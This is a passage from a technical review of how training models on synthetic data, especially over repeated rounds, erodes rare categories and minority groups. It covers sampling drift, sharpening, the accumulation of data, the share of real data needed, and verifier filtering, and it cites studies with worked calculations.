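Training on synthetic data hurts students more on some tasks than on others. In the tests by Lago and colleagues, students trained on data from Gemma 3 12B labeled 80.5% of words with the right part of speech, compared with 93.0% for students trained on human data. On the harder task of identifying which word each word in a sentence depends on, students trained on Gemma's data scored 24.9%, compared with 93.2%, because Gemma often got the structure wrong. Classifying news by topic is easier for a generator. On that task, as described earlier, students trained on data generated with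 varied attributes did better on the four rarest topics than students trained on real articles. Retrieval and base-model drafts have also improved students' average scores, but the average could rise even if performance on a rare class fell.

### Few results for groups of people

Very few studies report how training on synthetic data changes a student's accuracy for particular demographic groups or rare entities. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a student can exaggerate the generator's stereotypes and work less well for some groups. The skewed datasets described earlier make this likely, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

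*Cyborg Data* (2025) is one of the few studies that break results down by demographic group, although only its labels were synthetic. A teacher model scored essays by real students, and student models then trained on a mixture of its scores and human ones. The student models' scores were slightly too high on average compared with the original scores. This average does not reveal that the teacher scored individual demographic groups too low and became stricter when it had fewer human-scored essays to learn from.

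## What happens over repeated rounds of training

When a student model becomes the generator for the next student, each round starts without whatever the previous round lost. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 real texts, has it write 1,000 new ones, trains a second model on those alone, and repeats the process. Rare categories disappear even if every model learns its data perfectly, because each one learns from a finite sample.

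### Losses from sampling alone

If each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, a category missing from one dataset cannot appear in any later one, because the model trained on that dataset gives it zero probability. As in the first section's example, a category with a share of 0.1% has about a 37% chance of being missing from 1,000 examples.

A category that survives the first sample is at risk again in the second. If it got one example out of 1,000, its expected count in the next dataset is also one, and the chance of losing it is 37% again. The table shows the probability that a category has disappeared by a given dataset:

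| Dataset | True share 0.1% | True share 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (real texts) | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5th | 73% | 4% |
| 10th | 84% | 18% |
| 50th | 96% | 68% |

The category's expected share never changes, because the few cases where it survives with more examples than it started with offset the cases where it disappears. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, prove that this constant expected share leads to collapse. The actual share changes at random until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays. The chance that a category is the only one to survive equals its share of the first dataset. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares the process to genetic drift, in which gene variants disappear from a small population by chance.

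Overall diversity shrinks much more slowly. Pick two texts at random from a dataset of n, putting the first back before picking the second. With probability 1/n they are the same text, so they match. Otherwise they are two separate draws from the previous model, and they differ with that model's own probability, 1 − C, where C is its collision probability. On average, then,

1 − C(next) = (1 − 1/n) · (1 − C)

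With 1,000 texts per round, this measure of diversity, 1 − C, falls by only 1% over ten rounds and takes 693 rounds to halve. In the clinic with 500 rare conditions, about 420 of them would be gone by the tenth dataset, but 1 − C would have fallen only from 0.95 to 0.94.

Larger datasets slow the losses and shift them to rarer categories. With a million examples, a 0.1% category is likely to survive for a long time, but a one-in-a-million category has the same 37% chance of being missing from the first sample. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) estimates how many distinct words remain after each round when a simple word-sequence model trains repeatedly on its own text, starting from Wikipedia articles. Reducing the vocabulary to one word would take on the order of a million rounds, so the number of words remaining is a far more informative measure than the time to total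 collapse.

Real language models don't copy frequencies exactly. They give some probability to word combinations that are absent from their training data, so a lost category can occasionally return. For the same reason, they can generate things that no real text contains.

### Sharpening compounds

A real generator also favors its most likely outputs because of post-training and sampling settings. If each round raises the probabilities to a power γ and rescales them, k rounds raise them to the power γᵏ.

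If a group starts with a 1% share and the exponent is a mild 1.1, its share falls to 0.6% after one round, 0.06% after five and 0.0007% after ten. A dataset of 1,000 texts would then have less than a 1% chance of mentioning the group, compared with about 82% after ten rounds of sampling alone. With an exponent of 2, a single round cuts the share from 1% to 0.01%. Generating more texts does not slow the decline, because the exponent reduces the share by the same amount however many texts there are.

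Associations between traits grow stronger in the same way. If 60% of the managers in the first dataset are men, an exponent of 1.1 raises that share to 74% after ten rounds and 94% after twenty. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of how bias grows in such feedback loops (Wyllie and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that synthetic data amplifies bias. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) notes that feedback loops have been found to disproportionately harm the representation of minority groups. Sharpening is only one possible cause, since any small disadvantage that recurs every round will compound.

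### The early experiments

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. It reported that the tails of the original distribution disappear when models train indiscriminately on generated content, and that this happens in language models, small image generators and simple statistical models.

Their language experiment used OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later version on text from the version before. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses a 2023 version of the study, reports that perplexity on real text rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The later models mostly wrote text that the first model would have given a high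 probability, along with some that it would never have written.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue that this result shows neither an endless rise in loss nor a disappearing tail. They are right about the loss, but their claim about the tail is doubtful, because as a model generates more text that its ancestor assigned high probability, it probably generates less that the ancestor assigned low probability.

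In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models repeatedly on generated text for several English writing tasks and measured the diversity of vocabulary, grammar and meaning. Diversity fell consistently from round to round, and it fell most in creative tasks. One plausible reason is that prompts for less creative tasks supply more of the content, which leaves less for the model to choose.

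### Replacing the data or adding to it

In the process described so far, the developer discards all earlier data after each round. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on this assumption, which is unrealistic for models trained on web text because old pages stay online when new ones appear. They reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of model collapse, including any rise in average loss, an endless rise, shrinking variance and the disappearance of rare data. Researchers had drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they used different definitions.

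Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) tested adding each round's output to all the earlier data instead of replacing that data. According to a summary by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, the loss on real data kept growing when new data replaced old, but stayed bounded when data accumulated.

The category model explains why. Suppose the developer keeps the 1,000 real texts and adds 1,000 generated ones each round. By round t, the newest batch is only 1/t of the total, so its random errors shift the overall shares by only 1/t as much. The loss of diversity depends on the square of that shift, so it falls from 1/n per round to 1/(nt²). Multiplying the factors for every round, however many there are, gives

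(1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/4n)(1 − 1/9n)… = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 1,000, this factor is 0.998. On average, accumulation therefore reduces diversity by at most about 0.2% in total, while replacement reduces it by that much every two rounds. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the same factor for the variance of a normal distribution and credits it to Kazdan and colleagues (2025).

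Accumulation also keeps every category in the first sample from disappearing, because the original examples stay in the data, but it can't bring back categories that the first sample missed.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) simulates models that learn only from the last few generations of data, and finds that including more generations delays total collapse but doesn't prevent it. When the training data came from all earlier models' output, only one of 100 runs ended with a single surviving token within 500 rounds, even though each model learned from just ten tokens.

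The developer can also generate more text each round. If the dataset starts at 1,000 texts and doubles every round, sampling removes only about 0.2% of diversity in total, even if the developer discards the old data. But neither keeping old data nor generating more text corrects a generator that sharpens its output.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also argue that total collapse would be extremely slow even under replacement. They calculate that the expected number of rounds before only one outcome remains is proportional to the number of examples, n, multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution. The entropy factor can't hold for very varied data, because after about 2n rounds, on average, every example is a copy of a single one from the first dataset. Their conclusion still holds after this correction, since with a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions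 of models before the collapse became noticeable. Rare items can disappear much sooner, however. An item expected to appear once in a dataset, whatever the dataset's size, has a 37% chance of being lost in the first round.

Accumulation describes the public web better than it describes some organizations' data. A bank that must delete customers' letters after a few years but keeps the synthetic ones would be closer to replacement.

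### Stable loss with a shrinking tail

Like average accuracy, average loss can stay nearly constant while a model gets much worse at rare text. If a group's writing makes up 0.1% of a test set and the model's loss on it doubles from 3 to 6, the average rises by only 0.003. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues accept this point. They predict that average loss will stay bounded, but they expect models to lose some of the tail and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. Jarvis and colleagues worry about low-resource communities for this reason, and describe the threat as models becoming narrow instead of producing gibberish.

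Accumulation does not prevent a category from being diluted. If every generated batch is the same size as the real data and leaves a category out, that category's share of the pool falls to half its original value after one batch and to a tenth after nine. Coverage still looks perfect because all of the original examples remain in the pool.

Even a category's share can be misleading. Zhang, Du and Luhan trained small generators of clothing, shoe and bag images for six rounds on mixtures of new real images and the previous generator's output, some of it with added noise. By the end, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had made the actual bags less typical. The text equivalent would be a dataset with a steady 1% of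 "access" complaints, more and more of which were really about something else.

Different models can also converge when they share a pool of text. Wang, Pang and colleagues gave three older chat models a pool of 20 human posts about cryptocurrency. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the pool, wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin, and added it to the pool. A measure of the distance between the models' average answers fell from over 20 to about 5. By the end, all three predicted mainstream adoption with market volatility and security concerns, and the original human posts made up only a tenth of the pool. The models were not trained during the experiment, and some of the convergence may have come from the growing amount of text they had in common.

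### How much real data is enough

Papers from 2026 give very different answers to this question, mainly because they make different assumptions about the generator.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the most optimistic answer. Their "model" is a normal distribution with a mean and a covariance. Each round adds a batch of real and generated points to all the earlier data, and the model learns from everything without knowing which points are real. They prove that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

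Σ (real share of the batch) × (batch's share of all data so far) = ∞

Any fixed share of real data, even 1%, satisfies this condition. With batches of equal size, the second factor is roughly 1/t, so the real share can shrink toward zero if it does so slowly enough. A share that falls as 1/ln t satisfies the condition, but one that falls as 1/√t does not.

Convergence can still take impractically long. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error in the mean falls as fast as it would with real data alone, but above half it falls more slowly. When 90% of each batch is generated, the equations imply that the squared error falls as t^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for real data alone.

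The result also assumes that the generator samples from its learned distribution without sharpening it. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, include sharpening by sampling at a temperature T. Their models learn a set of categories from accumulating data, with μ human examples for every synthetic one. The shares θ settle where

θ = [τ(θ) + μθ₀] / (1 + μ)

Here θ₀ stands for the true shares and τ(θ) for the shares after the temperature has been applied. Solving this for the bank's complaints, with a temperature of 0.5 applied to whole subjects, gives these long-run shares:

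| Real texts in each batch | Cards | Fees | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 90% | 62% | 29% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 77% | 17% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 3% | 1.0% |
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Real data prevents total collapse in every row except the last, but it doesn't restore the true shares. When the generator hardly ever writes about a rare category, nearly all examples of it come from real texts, so its long-run share is roughly its true share multiplied by the fraction of the data that is real. Jarvis and colleagues quote an estimate that generated content made up about 30% of the internet in 2025. If that figure were right and stayed constant, a category that generators never wrote about would settle at about 70% of its true share.

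The table probably overstates the problem for pre-training, where much of the synthetic text consists of rewritten web pages that keep their original subjects.

Marchi and colleagues prove that the shares stay close to this long-run solution if the ratio of human to synthetic data is high enough. The required ratio rises steeply as the rarest category gets smaller. When the smallest share is 1% and the temperature is 1, their condition requires more than 20,000 human examples for every synthetic one. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because there is no sharpening at a temperature of 1, and if training is also accurate, their equation converges to the true shares with any amount of human data.

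The difference between generators also helps explain an older disagreement about whether mixing in real data prevents collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that it generally doesn't unless the synthetic fraction shrinks toward zero. The paper defines synthetic data as data from any distribution that deviates from the real one. If the deviation persists, as it does with sharpening, any fixed share of synthetic data leaves a permanent error. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the deviation shrinks as the estimates improve, so the error can disappear.

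### The claim that one real example is enough

The news article *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) reported that even tiny amounts of human data might stop AI from degrading itself. *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (King's College London, 2026) states that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases". Both are based on a paper in *Physical Review Letters*, whose earlier preprint is *Lost in Retraining*.

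In their preprint, Jangjoo and colleagues studied exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models, and added one outside data point in every round. In their examples, this prevented total collapse even when the number of generated points was extremely large. They caution that the benefit depends in general on the model and on where the outside data comes from, and they hope to test the idea on neural networks.

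Avoiding total collapse also does little to preserve rare categories. Suppose each dataset has 1,000 generated texts and one real text. A category with a true share of 0.1% would enter through a real text about once every 1,000 rounds and usually disappear within a few rounds, so it would be missing from roughly 99% of the datasets.

Token-level editing instead keeps nearly all of the human text, but the proof that it prevents collapse doesn't cover a developer who makes about the same number of edits every round. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out that the proof requires the number of edits to shrink by a fixed proportion each round, while a test with GPT-2 showed only a slight decline.

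### Filtering between rounds

A filter can add information that the generator lacks. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a model generates examples, an outside verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model retrains on the accepted ones. The verifier can be a person or a stronger model.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. Without a verifier, the digits degraded badly and lost their variety. With one, they became sharp and looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Information from the verifier had in effect replaced some of the missing data.

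For linear regression, Yi and colleagues prove that the model's estimate converges to the center of the verifier's knowledge. The verifier's strictness affects how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to. Filtering reduces random error but adds the verifier's bias, so a model can improve for a few rounds and then get worse.

Suppose the true share of access complaints is 10%, the generator starts at 15%, and the verifier accepts texts as though the right share were 6%. If each round closes a third of the gap to 6%, the share falls from 15% to 12%, 10%, 8.7% and 7.8%. It matches the true share after two rounds, but a developer who took this as evidence that the filter works would keep training and push the share below 10%.

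The bias is likely to be worst when the verifier has data on only part of the population. Qiao and colleagues consider hospitals and banks that can't pool their records, so each judges synthetic data against its own limited sample. Such a filter accepts texts that resemble local cases and rejects valid ones that are common elsewhere.

In one mathematical model, the developer keeps all earlier data, as in the accumulation experiments, but each round adds only the generated examples closest to a preferred point. The variance then falls to zero as a power of the number of rounds. Accumulation no longer protects diversity, because the filter keeps narrowing the pool and the original data becomes a smaller share of it. The assumption of a single preferred point is strong, and a filter that accepted several kinds of text would presumably reduce diversity less.

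Even a much milder filter can remove a small group if it runs every round. The filter in the first section's example kept 80% of ordinary texts and 40% of those about a rare group. If each dataset replaces the last, five rounds of this filter reduce the group from 1% of texts to about 0.03%, even without sampling loss or sharpening.

As a partial remedy, Qiao and colleagues have several institutions build a shared reference distribution without exchanging raw records, then filter against it. This reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments on skewed data. The shared reference can only include cases that at least one institution has recorded, so the filter would still treat a group missing from all their records as an error.
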